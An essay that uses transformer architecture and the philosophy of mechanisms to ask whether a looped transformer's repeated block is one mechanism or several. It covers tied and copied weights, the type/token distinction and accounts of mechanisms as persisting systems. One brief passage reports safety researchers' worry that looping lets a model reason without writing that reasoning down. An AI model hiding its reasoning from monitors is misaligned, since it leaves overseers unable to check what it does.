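# Whether a looped transformer applies one mechanism repeatedly

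## Looped transformers and networks of copied layers

A looped transformer is a neural network that passes its internal state through some or all of its layers several times, sometimes dozens, before it gives an output, using the same stored numbers each time. Most transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, run each layer only once for every piece of text they produce. Engineers like the looped design because it adds steps of computation without adding stored numbers. It also raises a question in the philosophy of science. The repeated layers may be one mechanism that acts again on its own output, or each repetition may be a separate mechanism of the same kind, as it would be in a longer network whose layers were copies of one another.

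### Parameters, hidden states and passes

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay constant while the model runs. They determine how each layer transforms its input. The model splits a text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a vector, or list of numbers. The hidden state is the set of these vectors, one for each position in the text, at a given point in the computation. It differs from text to text, and each layer changes it.

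A transformer layer updates the hidden state in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes how much to draw from each earlier position and mixes in information in those proportions. The parameters fix the rule for computing the proportions, but the proportions themselves depend on the hidden state. Second, a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

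The block is the layer or stack of layers that a looped transformer repeats, and a pass is one application of the block to the hidden state. (Many papers call a single layer a block.) *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of looping in models of up to a billion parameters. In one, the output of the last layer goes back to the first, so layers A, B and C run in the order ABCABC. In another, each layer finishes all its repetitions before the next one starts, which gives AABBCC. A model can also loop only its middle layers and run the opening and closing ones once. For a fixed number of parameters, looping the whole stack generally gave the best predictions, but looping only the middle worked better when training compute was limited. More passes helped up to a point, after which the gains levelled off or reversed.

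### The loop, the copied layers and the ordinary network

Write h(1) for the hidden state that enters the block and h(t+1) for the hidden state after pass t. If F is the function that the block computes and θ stands for its parameters, a looped transformer follows the rule

h(t+1) = F(h(t); θ).

Only the hidden state changes from one pass to the next. Many looped models also feed the original input, e, back in on every pass, a technique called input injection. The rule then becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t), e; θ).

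A standard transformer has no loop, and each of its blocks has parameters of its own:

h(t+1) = F(h(t); θ_t).

The two rules differ only in the subscript on θ. The subscript allows the parameters to vary from block to block but does not require them to, so there are three networks to compare. The loop has a single parameter set that it uses on all T passes, so its parameters are called tied. The copied layers are T successive blocks with separate parameter sets that hold equal values, θ_1 = θ_2 = … = θ_T. The ordinary untied network also has T separate sets, but their values differ, as they do in practice in any transformer trained in the usual way.

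A toy block with one parameter is enough to run all three. Let F(h) = wh + 1, where the hidden state is a single number, and let w = 2. With an input of 1, the loop's first pass gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and its second gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The copied layers store two numbers, w_1 = 2 and w_2 = 2. Their first block turns 1 into 3 and their second turns 3 into 7. An ordinary untied network with w_1 = 2 and w_2 = 3 also reaches 3 after its first block, but then goes on to 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. (Training could later pull the two copied numbers apart, whereas the loop has only one number to adjust.)

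The match between the loop and the copied layers holds for any input and any block. Both networks receive the same text, so they start in the same hidden state. If they enter pass t in the same state, each applies F with equal parameter values to equal inputs, so they also enter pass t+1 in the same state. Their states therefore match after every pass up to T. Input injection does not change this, because e is the same for both. The same argument applies to each layer inside the block, so the states between its layers match as well.

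The looped and copied networks agree only under two conditions. First, the copied network needs as many copies as the loop makes passes, so if a user can raise the number of passes, each setting corresponds to a different copied network. Second, any randomness must be the same in both. Some looped models start from a random hidden state, for example, so the copied network must start from the same state.

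Wang and Reid (2026) use this equivalence in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They study looped models with a technique built for ordinary transformers, which estimates how a small change to the hidden state at one layer alters the hidden state at a later one. They wrote an adapter that unrolls the loop into a chain with one block for each pass, then ran the existing software on that chain. The resulting derivatives are exact for the unrolled chain. Because they are taken with respect to hidden states, with the parameters held fixed, they must be the same for the loop and the copied layers.

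A looped transformer does differ from a network of copied layers in storage. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2 3B, a small model from July 2026 that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. This makes 44 layer applications, and the 23rd reuses the parameters of layer 1. A conventional transformer with 44 distinct layers would store about twice as many layer parameters and do about the same amount of arithmetic.

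### Looped models from 2018 to 2026

Looped transformers predate the recent attention to them. The Universal Transformer, described in 2018, applied one transformer layer repeatedly and could stop earlier at some text positions than at others. Recurrent neural networks had reused their parameters long before that, but from one word to the next, carrying a hidden state through the text. A looped transformer repeats its block at every position before it produces the next piece of text.

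Most of the experiments on what looped models do internally concern four research models. Huginn, from 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and puts a looped block of four layers between two opening and two closing layers that run once. The block starts from a random hidden state and receives the output of the opening layers again on every pass. During training, the number of passes varied at random, and the loss depended only on the final output. Users can choose the number of passes when they run the model, and Wang and Reid used 16.

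Ouro, which ByteDance released in October 2025, loops all of its layers. The version with 2.6 billion parameters sends the hidden state through its 48 layers four times, with no input injection. Training scored the prediction after each pass, so every pass had to end in a usable answer. A learned gate can in principle pick an earlier pass to answer from, but Raschka found that the released code still computes all four.

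*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies the other two, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, alongside Huginn and a smaller Ouro. Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary untied transformer from Meta's Llama family, which researchers converted into a looped one. It keeps separate opening and closing layers and loops a block in the middle. Parcae, with 770 million parameters, was trained with loops from the start, and its designers took particular care to keep the hidden state stable over many passes. Both use input injection. Blayney and colleagues compared attention in all four models over eight passes, and ran them for 128 passes to see whether the hidden state settles.

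In 2026 looping moved into commercial models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, announced in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) that the model runs its middle layers three times for every token. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), counts 5.4 billion active parameters per token if the looped layers are counted once per pass, and 3.1 billion if each parameter is counted once. Three days later the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.4. In the lab's description, quoted in *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026), a group of layers with shared weights runs several times, and each pass refines the hidden state left by the previous one. Z.ai said the 750-billion-parameter model was comparable to models three or four times its size, but *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that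 the release contained no benchmark scores for the model itself.

| Model | Layers before the loop | Looped layers | Passes | Layers after the loop | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 | 4 | 16 (adjustable) | 2 | 68 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 192 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 26 | 28 | 2 | 24 | 106 |

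It is less clear whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped. Shortly before its release in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that it is. The report alarmed some safety researchers, because looping lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This reply seems to confirm that Astra uses looping, but the public statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Raschka noted that a conventional stack with more layers would fit this statement equally well. He still thought looping highly likely, but stressed that OpenAI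 had not officially confirmed it. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four loops.

### One mechanism or many

People tend to explain looped transformers in two ways. Kahn describes a block that receives its own output and applies the same mathematical operations each time. Raschka suggests thinking of looping as "similar to making the model bigger but with weight sharing". Wang and Reid relay a similar remark, that a recurrent network is the special case of a layered network in which the layers' weights are tied. The arithmetic is the same in both descriptions, but they suggest different answers about how many mechanisms are involved.

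On a minimal definition used by philosophers of science, a mechanism consists of organised parts whose activities and interactions produce or constitute some phenomenon. In a heart, the parts are chambers and valves, the activities are contracting and opening, and the phenomenon is the circulation of blood. For a transformer block, the phenomenon could be the change from h(t) to h(t+1). The parts might include the attention components and feedforward networks, with their parameters, and the organisation would be the order in which they act and the connections between them.

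The distinction between types and tokens is also needed. A type is a general kind, and a token is a particular thing or event of that kind: two copies of a novel on a shelf are two tokens of one type. (Engineers also call the pieces of text that a model processes "tokens", which is an unrelated use.)

One answer is that a looped transformer contains a single mechanism, the block, which acts T times, taking its own previous output as input after the first pass. Similarly, a pump that circulates the same water is one pump, however many strokes it makes. The other answer is that each pass is a separate mechanism. A run with four passes would contain four instances of one type of mechanism, and the shared parameters would explain why they are so alike without making them one mechanism. On this view, the loop resembles the copied layers, which most people would readily describe as several blocks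 of the same kind.

The minimal definition lists what a mechanism needs but gives no rule for deciding whether parts at work on two occasions make up one mechanism or two. Philosophers also disagree over whether a mechanism is a system that persists between its operations or a process that happens once. Recording the hidden states in finer detail cannot settle the question, because they are the same in the loop and in the copied layers. Anyone who counts one mechanism in the loop and several in the copied layers has to base the distinction on something other than the hidden states.

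## What is shared, and how to count the passes

An engineer who says that every pass of a looped transformer uses numerically identical weights probably means that the numbers are equal. A philosopher who calls two things numerically identical means that they are really one thing, as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. The copied layers have numerically identical weights only in the engineer's sense, because they hold equal values in separate parameter sets. The loop also meets the philosopher's definition, because every pass uses the same parameter set.

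Programming languages need both notions. In an example from University of Toronto course notes, x and y are separate Python lists that each contain 1, 2 and 3, and z is a second name for x. Python's == operator compares values, so it returns true for x and y and for x and z. The "is" operator checks whether two names refer to the same object, so it returns true for x and z but false for x and y.

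Changing a stored value shows the difference. If a program alters x, z changes too, but y does not. The same happens with the toy block from the previous section, F(h) = wh + 1, which takes both networks from 1 to 3 to 7 when w = 2. If one stored number is changed from 2 to 3, both passes of the loop change because both use w, and the states become 1, 4, 13. In the copied layers, changing w_1 leaves w_2 at 2, so the states become 1, 4, 9.

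Whether a model has one parameter set or eight equal ones matters less if nobody will ever edit the numbers. According to the Python documentation's *Objects, values and types*, two newly created empty lists are always separate objects, but two names set to 1 may or may not refer to the same object. A program can change a list but not the number 1, so storing that number once or twice doesn't affect the results. A finished model with frozen weights is similar, though editing the weights could still reveal whether there is one set or eight.

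### Four candidates for sameness

Four things could stay the same from pass to pass: the parameter values, the function they determine, the parameter set specified in the model's definition, and the copy of the parameters that a machine stores.

The weight values are the same on every pass through the loop and in every block of the copied layers, so they do not distinguish the two networks.

The function does not distinguish them either. It is the rule that assigns an output state to every possible input state, and in mathematics two functions that agree on every input are the same function. Eight blocks with equal parameters therefore compute one function, just as eight pocket calculators can all compute square roots. Blocks can also compute the same function with their parameter values stored in a different order. The units inside a feedforward network have no natural order, so an engineer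 can renumber them, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, without changing the function.

The two networks have different parameter sets, and papers on looping reflect this in their notation. Ekbote and colleagues explain that the index on a looped model's hidden state counts repeated applications rather than distinct layers. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which compares looped transformers with untied ones, uses t to number the passes of a shared block and ℓ to number distinct layers.

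Counting layer names is an unreliable way to count parameter sets, because two names can refer to the same weights. Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors*, a documentation page for a file format that stores weights, describes a small network in which a and b are two names for the same layer. The network applies a and then b, so it is in effect a two-pass loop. Its list of contents has separate entries for a and b, but the saved file takes up 41 kilobytes instead of about 80 because the weights are shared.

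Even when a model's definition ties layers to the same weights, a machine can store several copies of those weights in memory. When engineers split a model across several chips, the training library described in DeepSpeed's *Pipeline Parallelism* puts a replica of a tied layer in every section that reuses it and keeps the replicas synchronized.

The loop is defined with one parameter set, whereas the copied layers have several, so many machines store only one copy of the loop's parameters. Parameter budgets can follow the same definition. *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets* (2026) counts a looped model's parameters once, whatever the number of passes. *DeepLoop* (2026) calls the stored blocks "physical" and describes each round of the loop as another visit to them.

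### Types, tokens and occurrences

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the terms "type" and "token" for this kind of counting in 1906, starting from the practice of counting the words in a book. A page may contain twenty tokens of the single word type "the".

*Types and Tokens*, David Liebesman's current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reprints most of Peirce's passage, which defines a token in two ways. A token may be a "Single event which happens once", whose identity is limited to that happening, or a single object, which is in one place at any one instant. A spoken word is a token of the first kind and is over within a second. A printed word is a token of the second kind, and it can last for centuries and take part in thousands of events, such as readings.

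To describe a diagram of a network, we need a third notion, the occurrence, because the boxes in the diagram are neither types nor tokens of the block. Linda Wetzel explains occurrences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older *Types and Tokens* entry, which Liebesman's has replaced, using Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose." A printed copy of the line has ten word tokens. The line itself, which every copy reproduces, is a type with no location, so it cannot be made of printed words. It cannot be made of ten word types either, since it uses only three. Logicians say that it contains ten occurrences of words: four of "rose", three of "is" and three of "a".

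An occurrence is an appearance of something at a position in a larger structure. The number 1 occurs twice in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, although there is only one number 1. Particular things can also occur more than once. Wetzel mentions a person who occurs twice in the sequence of New Jersey's million-dollar lottery winners.

Some philosophers find this suspicious. Wetzel reports that Peter Simons concluded in 1982 that one thing cannot occur twice unless there are two tokens of it. She answers by treating an expression as a sequence, which pairs positions with things, so positions 2 and 4 can both be paired with the number 1. Slot mereology, a theory of parts and wholes from 2013, extends the idea beyond sequences. In this theory, a whole has slots, and one thing can fill several of them. *The Counting Problem of Slot Mereology* argues that the original theory does not correctly count how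 many times a whole has a part, and proposes new axioms. Wetzel's sequences are enough for a simple chain of passes, though, since the positions already have numbers.

It is also easy to mistake a property that something has only in a particular position for a property of the thing itself. *Terms in Bondage* (Salmon, 2006) draws this distinction for language: a variable such as x may have one semantic role in itself and another as it occurs in a particular formula. The distinction is also useful for a looped block, which feeds the layers that produce the output on its last pass but not on its first. This difference between passes is compatible with there being only one block.

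### A table for eight passes

One of the models in *Inside the Loop* has a block of four layers and runs it eight times, which makes 32 layer evaluations with 3.22 million parameters. An untied 32-layer model performs the same number of evaluations with 25.72 million. Eight copied blocks would need about as many parameters as the untied model, since each would have its own set. (The looped model also adds a vector to the hidden state that marks which pass it is on, so the copied network would have to add the same vectors.)

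Here are the counts for the loop and for its copied counterpart, taking the four-layer block as the unit.

| What to count | Loop | Copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| Block types | 1 | 1 |
| Occurrences of the block in the unrolled diagram | 8 | 8 |
| Event tokens in one run | 8 | 8 |
| Parameter sets | 1 | 8 |

In the first row, blocks count as the same type when they have the same layout and equal parameter values. By this definition an ordinary untied network has eight block types, but it would have one if layout alone determined the type.

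The second row depends on how someone draws the network, and the same model can be drawn in different ways. Unrolled, the loop is a chain of eight boxes, so the block occurs eight times. Rolled up, it is one box with an arrow from its output back to its input and a note to repeat eight times, so the block occurs once. A drawing could also show two passes side by side and repeat the pair four times, so the block occurs twice.

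The same shift occurs in computer programs. A tutorial for PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, defines a small model that reuses one parameter a random number of times. The formula with that parameter appears once in the program, inside a loop. But PyTorch builds a new graph of the computation on every run, and the parameter may occur in that graph twice, once or not at all. The count in the program can therefore differ from the count in the graph, and both are correct.

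The copied layers can't be accurately rolled up into one block with an arrow from its output back to its input, because the first block's output goes to a second block with its own parameters. Diagrams of ordinary transformers often show a single layer marked "N×", but readers take this as shorthand for N layers. A rolled-up drawing is accurate for the loop because every pass uses the same parameters, so the drawing adds no independent evidence that the loop contains one mechanism.

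Occurrences record order, which the totals leave out. Ekbote and colleagues point out that a model that loops in the order ABCABC uses the same stored parameters and performs the same number of layer evaluations as one that loops in the order AABBCC. Every total in a table would be the same for the two models, but A occurs at positions 1 and 4 in the first and at positions 1 and 2 in the second.

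The last row can be a matter of degree. Ekbote and colleagues also trained models that adjust the shared weights slightly on each pass. In the simplest version, each pass has its own adapter, which is added to a weight matrix. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than the weight matrix. For models of 300 million parameters with up to eight passes, the various kinds of adapter added between 1.1% and 4.3% to the parameter count, excluding the parameters that turn text into vectors, whereas doubling the number of layers added 51.4%. With eight passes, the simplest version has one large set of parameters used on every pass and eight small sets, each used on only one.

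### One object and eight events

If we count mechanisms and passes separately, both descriptions of the loop can be true, just as one door can open eight times. "One mechanism acts repeatedly" is true if a mechanism is an object with the block's parameters among its parts, because the loop has one such object and uses it eight times. "Each pass is a distinct token" is true of the passes as events. For example, the third pass starts from a different hidden state than the fourth and ends before the fourth begins.

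It confuses objects with events to infer that the loop contains eight objects because each pass is a token, or that only one thing happens because there is a single parameter set. Peirce's definition allows both objects and events to be tokens, so anyone who says the loop has one mechanism token, or eight, has to say which kind they mean.

"One mechanism" can also refer to a type. Liebesman gives the example of a factory that makes only Honda Civics. Even if it has made three of them, one can truly say that it produces exactly one car. In this sense, the copied layers also contain exactly one mechanism. The claim that a looped transformer applies "the same mechanism" on every pass may therefore be true of the copied layers too. To distinguish the loop from the copied layers, the claim has to be about an object rather than a type.

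A language model runs again for each new piece of text it generates, so even a block that isn't looped acts repeatedly. While the model generates 100 pieces, the looped block makes 800 passes, and each of the eight copied blocks acts 100 times. Only the looped block acts several times within one run, working on its own previous output from the second pass on.

Philosophers of science still disagree about whether "mechanism" names the object or the event, so they could agree on every number in the table and still give different answers about the loop. Liebesman imagines a version of English that has no word "word", but has "wordy" for word types and "wordo" for word tokens. Its speakers would never be unsure how many wordys or wordos are on a page. One could split "mechanism" the same way, using "device" for the object and "episode" for the event. The loop would then have one device and eight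 episodes, and the copied layers would have eight of each.

This vocabulary would remove the disagreement about the counts, but probably not all disagreement, since two people could accept it and still differ over whether to explain the model's behaviour in terms of the device or the episodes. Liebesman makes a related point about words: the type–token distinction holds between things in the world, so it would hold even in a language with no ambiguous word for them.

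### Whether a parameter set can be a token

A parameter set may not be an object token at all. Peirce's object tokens are in a single place at any one instant, but parameters are numbers, and numbers have no location. Miller's *Types and Tokens* describes the common view that types are abstract and tokens are concrete. If that view is right, the loop's parameter set looks more like a type. Its eight uses would be eight tokens of that type, and the table would contain no object that acts repeatedly.

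One variant of looping seems to favour this objection. In an ordinary loop, the second pass has to wait for the first. Ekbote and colleagues explain that in a Parallel Loop Transformer, the second pass instead receives what the first pass produced at the preceding token. When the model generates text one token at a time, that state is already available, so all the passes for the current token can run at once. Eight simultaneous passes can then use one parameter set. Since a pump cannot make eight strokes at the same time, the parameter set seems more like a recipe, a standard example of something abstract, which eight kitchens can follow at once.

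Allowing tokens to be abstract would not help much here, because a mechanism has to do something and an abstract token would not do anything. Liebesman considers a possible example of an abstract token, the number two as a token of the type "prime number". He notes that the example depends on substantial assumptions, and that if types are as plentiful as ordinary speech suggests, almost everything is a token of some type.

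A parameter set cannot simply be a collection of numbers. Collections with the same members are the same collection, so the copied layers would have a single parameter set, and the last row of the table would read 1 and 1. Training also changes the values in a parameter set without replacing the set, but a collection cannot change its members.

A parameter set is rather like a word in these respects. Wetzel lists eighteen earlier spellings of the noun "color", which has remained one word throughout. She also points out that English has two nouns with different origins that are both spelled "down", one for soft feathers and one for open high ground. Similarly, a parameter set can remain the same set while its values change, and two sets with equal values are still distinct. Miller and Liebesman both discuss the view that words are abstract artifacts, which people create but which have no location.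 The parameter set in a model's definition could be an artifact of this kind.

That would explain the 1 and the 8 in the table, but it concedes much of the objection. An abstract artifact does not multiply anything, and a physical machine is what transforms the hidden state. The claim that one mechanism acts repeatedly must therefore be about a block as some machine runs it, and whether it is true depends partly on the machine. If a chip keeps one copy of the block's weights in memory and reads it on every pass, then one concrete thing takes part in eight events, and the claim is true. If the same chip ran the copied layers, it would read eight regions of memory once each. The same circuits could do the arithmetic in both cases, so there is one object in the first case and eight in the second only if the stored weights count as parts of the mechanism.

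Machines that hold several replicas of a tied block are a harder case. The philosopher David Kaplan's view of words may help. As Miller reports it, Kaplan held that a word is a continuing thing whose stages are utterances and inscriptions. The replicas of a tied block could likewise be parts of one scattered object. Copying alone cannot be what unites them, because the copied layers might also have been made from a single block, and they would then form one object too. A better condition is that the replicas keep changing together. DeepSpeed's replicas meet this condition because the library combines their training updates so that they stay equal, while nothing keeps the copied layers equal after the first edit.

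The claim about events does not depend on whether the weights are stored in one place or in eight, because each pass is a physical event with its own input and output.

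## Mechanisms as systems that persist between operations

For one mechanism to act eight times, it must persist from one action to the next, as watches and hearts do. A watch that has ticked for ten years is still the same watch. Several philosophers of science use such systems as their model of a mechanism, and their account offers the most direct support for the claim that a looped transformer applies one mechanism repeatedly.

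### The toilet and the baseball

Stuart Glennan gave an early version of the account in 1996. He defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts, according to direct causal laws. Because the regularities inside mechanisms often have exceptions, which strict laws do not allow, by 2002 he had replaced laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". This means that a change in one part must dependably bring about a change in another without working through a third part, as happens with two meshed gears in a watch.

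*Rethinking mechanistic explanation* (Glennan, 2002) contrasts Glennan's complex systems with Wesley Salmon's account of mechanisms as networks of causal processes. *Mechanisms* (Glennan, 2010) illustrates the difference with a toilet and a baseball. A toilet is a system of valves, levers and floats. A flush is a process, and it repeats reliably because the parts stay in the same arrangement. When a batter hits a ball through a window, the bat, ball and window also take part in a process, but they don't form a system. They never had a stable arrangement, and the batter may miss the next pitch.

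Glennan calls cases like the baseball "ephemeral mechanisms". The bat and the ball are durable and behave predictably when they meet, but their arrangement on that occasion is gone a moment later. He concedes that his 1996 theory of causation did not cover such cases. The minimal definition now in wide use does cover them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), it omits any mention of regularity so that a mechanism may work only once. A mechanism therefore does not have to be stable, but stability allows the same mechanism to work again.

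Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They use the heart as an example. Their definition lists parts and operations separately, so the two can be counted separately. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day with the same four chambers.

There is a difficulty about what happens when the system is idle. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, quotes Glennan's statement that "mechanisms are things (or objects)" and objects that a stopped watch, which neither acts nor produces anything, cannot be a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise lists objects that are doing nothing among the things that are not mechanisms. A defender of the systems account can accept this with a small change of wording: the system lasts, and it is a mechanism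 whenever it is working. A watch that stops on Monday and starts again on Wednesday is then one system that was a mechanism twice. (Philosophers who identify the mechanism with the working itself would count two.)

### Counting systems in the two networks

We can apply the account to a looped transformer by treating the change from h(t) to h(t+1) as the phenomenon. The toy block F(h) = 2h + 1 has two parts, one that doubles its input and one that adds 1 to the result. Raising the input by 1 always raises the doubler's output by 2, the kind of dependable relation Glennan requires. On the loop's second pass the input is 3 instead of 1, but the doubler and adder are the same ones that worked on the first pass, connected in the same order. The loop therefore contains one system, an object token, which operates T times in T passes.

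In the copied layers, the output of the first block goes to a second doubler, which has its own stored 2, and then to a second adder. An engineer could delete the first pair and the second would still work. By the same standard, there are two systems of one type, and each operates once in a run. Both persist between runs, as the loop's block does, since the next run will use them again. The copied layers differ from the loop in how many persistent systems a single run uses.

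A real block is less rigid than a doubler and an adder. Its attention proportions depend on the hidden state, so position 7 in the text may draw mostly on position 2 during one pass and mostly on position 5 during the next. Each connection lasts for a single pass, but the block is still a stable system because the parameters that make the connections stay in place. A telephone exchange is stable for the same reason, since its equipment remains after each call ends. One could describe each pass as an ephemeral mechanism made from durable parts, like the meeting of a bat and a ball, but nothing comparable to the parameters brings the bat and ball together again.

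The number of operations is less certain than the number of systems. The Parallel Loop Transformer runs all the passes for the current piece of text at the same time. Ekbote and colleagues describe a batch that holds the inputs for every pass and goes through the shared layers in one invocation. The shared layers are one system whether we count that invocation as one operation or as one operation per pass.

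### Whether weights are working parts

All of this assumes that the parameters are parts of the mechanism, which one might deny. A weight keeps the same value before, during and after a pass, while the activations, which the block computes from the hidden state, are new on every pass. If only the activations are working parts, then the parameters are standing conditions, like the temperature of the room in which a watch runs, and no working part persists from one pass to the next.

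One possible reply is an analogy with enzymes. An enzyme converts one molecule, releases the product and takes up another, and biochemists do not count a new enzyme for each molecule. Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish the active part in an operation, which starts or maintains it, from the passive part, which the operation changes. In the breakdown of glucose, the enzyme is the active part of each reaction, and the substances that enter and leave the reaction are the passive parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that representations play a comparable passive role in systems that process information. If so, the hidden state and the activations are passive parts, and it is no more surprising that they are new on every pass than that an enzyme receives fresh glucose.

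A ribosome, the structure in a cell that builds proteins, is a less clear comparison. It also works on new material each time, but its two halves separate after finishing a protein and may pair with different partners for the next, so only the halves persist. Similarly, if a computer discarded a block's weights after each pass and reloaded them from storage, the stored copy would persist, but each pass would use a new working copy.

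Both comparisons group the weights with the enzyme, but the fit is imperfect. A weight does not start a multiplication (the chip's circuits do), and the multiplication does not change the weight, so the weight is neither active nor passive on Bechtel and Abrahamsen's description. Kaiser's categories are wider. She holds that an entity can take part in an activity by allowing it to happen, and she points out that some mechanisms need a property to stay unchanged. A nerve impulse, for example, requires certain ion channels to remain open for a while. A weight that holds its value while the circuits read it could contribute in the same way.

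Carl Craver, another philosopher of mechanisms, proposed a test for whether something is a component. Changing what the part does should change the behaviour of the whole, and setting off the behaviour of the whole should change what the part does. Weights meet the first half, since changing the toy block's 2 to a 3 changes its output. Starting a pass causes the circuits to read a weight but doesn't alter its value, so weights meet the second half only if being read counts as something they do. If it doesn't count, weights might still be components, because Craver offered the test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

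A power supply also affects the output, but few people would call it part of the mechanism by which a block transforms a hidden state. The difference is probably specificity. A power cut stops every calculation alike, whereas changing one weight alters how particular outputs depend on particular inputs. That seems a good reason to treat weights as parts of the mechanism and electricity as a condition for its operation, although it goes beyond Craver's test.

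Someone who wants to count several mechanisms in the copied layers and one in the loop could not do so by rejecting this reasoning. The same circuits can run both networks, so each network would then contain one mechanism, or T short-lived ones if the circuits too are mere conditions.

### The whole run as one mechanism

According to a principle philosophers call "Glennan's Law", every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, so one cannot identify a mechanism without saying what it does. Someone who uses a language model probably wants to know how it arrives at its answer, and a single pass does not produce an answer. The mechanism for the answer includes any opening layers, every pass and any closing layers. If the phenomenon is the answer, the loop and the copied layers each contain one mechanism with T stages.

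It is normal for something to recur inside a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same entity may appear at several stages, engaged in the same activity or in different ones. Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain that cells make at most three molecules of ATP, which stores energy, for each oxygen they consume because the process that forms ATP occurs three times in a single chain of reactions. They call that process a mechanism too, even though it is only a step within the larger mechanism of respiration.

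Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. Glennan describes circuits of neurons that interact at synapses, which are themselves mechanisms with parts such as ion channels. A model can likewise be one mechanism for producing answers and contain a smaller mechanism for transforming hidden states. At the level of the whole model, the loop and the copied layers each count as one mechanism. One level down, the loop has a single component that works at T stages, while the copied layers have T components that each work at one stage. Whether a mechanism is repeated is a question about this lower level.

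Calling the run a mechanism also departs from the systems account, because a run starts and ends. The model lasts from run to run, so a defender of the account would say that the whole model is a mechanism and each run is one of its operations.

Treating a single pass as a phenomenon of its own is easier to justify in some models than in others. Ouro's training scored every pass, so one can say what each pass achieves without mentioning later passes. Huginn's intermediate states were trained only to lead to the final output. A researcher can still ask how Huginn's block gets from h(t) to h(t+1), but that question reflects the researcher's interest more than how the model was trained.

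### Where the repeated unit begins and ends

A looped block has a clear boundary in the program that defines it, but it is harder to say whether this is also the boundary of a mechanism. Kaiser starts from the idea that a mechanism's components are the things relevant to its phenomenon, and she reviews several ways of making "relevant" precise.

Natural boundaries such as cell membranes do not mark where a mechanism ends, because mechanisms cross them. Muscle contraction, for instance, involves neurotransmitters from outside the muscle fibre. Similarly, a looped block with input injection uses a signal from outside the block on every pass. Another proposal is to draw the boundary where interactions become weaker, but this needs a threshold, which researchers would set according to their purposes. In a transformer, this proposal would favour the edges of layers, where many internal calculations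 produce a single hidden state. But every layer has such an edge, so the proposal does not determine whether the unit is one layer or four.

Kaiser defends Craver's test against some of its critics, but she rejects his further requirement that a component lie inside the system whose behaviour it helps to explain. She also considers defining a component as a non-redundant member of a set of parts that together suffice for the phenomenon. This definition reflects the idea that no component produces the phenomenon alone, but it does not easily exclude things that merely accompany the real components.

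Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects more generally that mechanists have no rule for dividing a system into good parts. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when it is exposed to them. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels and the flow of charged particles. A rival explanation divides the neuron into four big chunks from one end to the other. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. The rival explanation is true and describes real causes, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation.

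Quarter-neurons pass the tests that mechanists have proposed. Researchers can detect their properties with different instruments and manipulate them to affect other things. Requiring a part's properties to be stable doesn't seem to exclude them either. A large lump of cell changes whenever any bit of it does, but the requirement can reasonably cover only the properties that matter to the neuron's behaviour, and in a quarter-neuron these are about as stable as the behaviour itself. Quarter-neurons also pass Craver's test, since altering one can alter the release, and stimulating the neuron alters each of them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen are surely right that dicing a system into cubes does not give working parts, but this doesn't supply the missing rule. Franklin-Hall also rejects accepting whatever parts scientists use, arguing that philosophers would then be reporting scientific practice without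 explaining it.

Her complaint applies to looped transformers. The table compares running one block of four layers (A, B, C and D) eight times with running eight copies of that block once each. Each row uses a different unit.

| Unit | Loop | Copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4 systems, 8 operations each | 32 systems, 1 operation each |
| One pass | 1 system, 8 operations | 8 systems, 1 operation each |
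| Two successive passes | 1 system, 4 operations | 4 systems, 1 operation each |
| The whole chain | 1 system, 1 operation | 1 system, 1 operation |

One could also take CDAB as the unit. It would operate seven times, with A and B left over at the start and C and D at the end.

If there is no rule for choosing a unit, no number is privileged, and "one mechanism operates eight times" is only one of several acceptable descriptions. The contrast between the networks depends less on the choice of unit. In every row except the last, the loop uses the same system more than once in a run and the copied layers do not. This is true even of a single weight, which the loop uses on eight passes and a copied block uses on one. Franklin-Hall's argument therefore weakens the claim about the number more than the claim that something in the loop works repeatedly.

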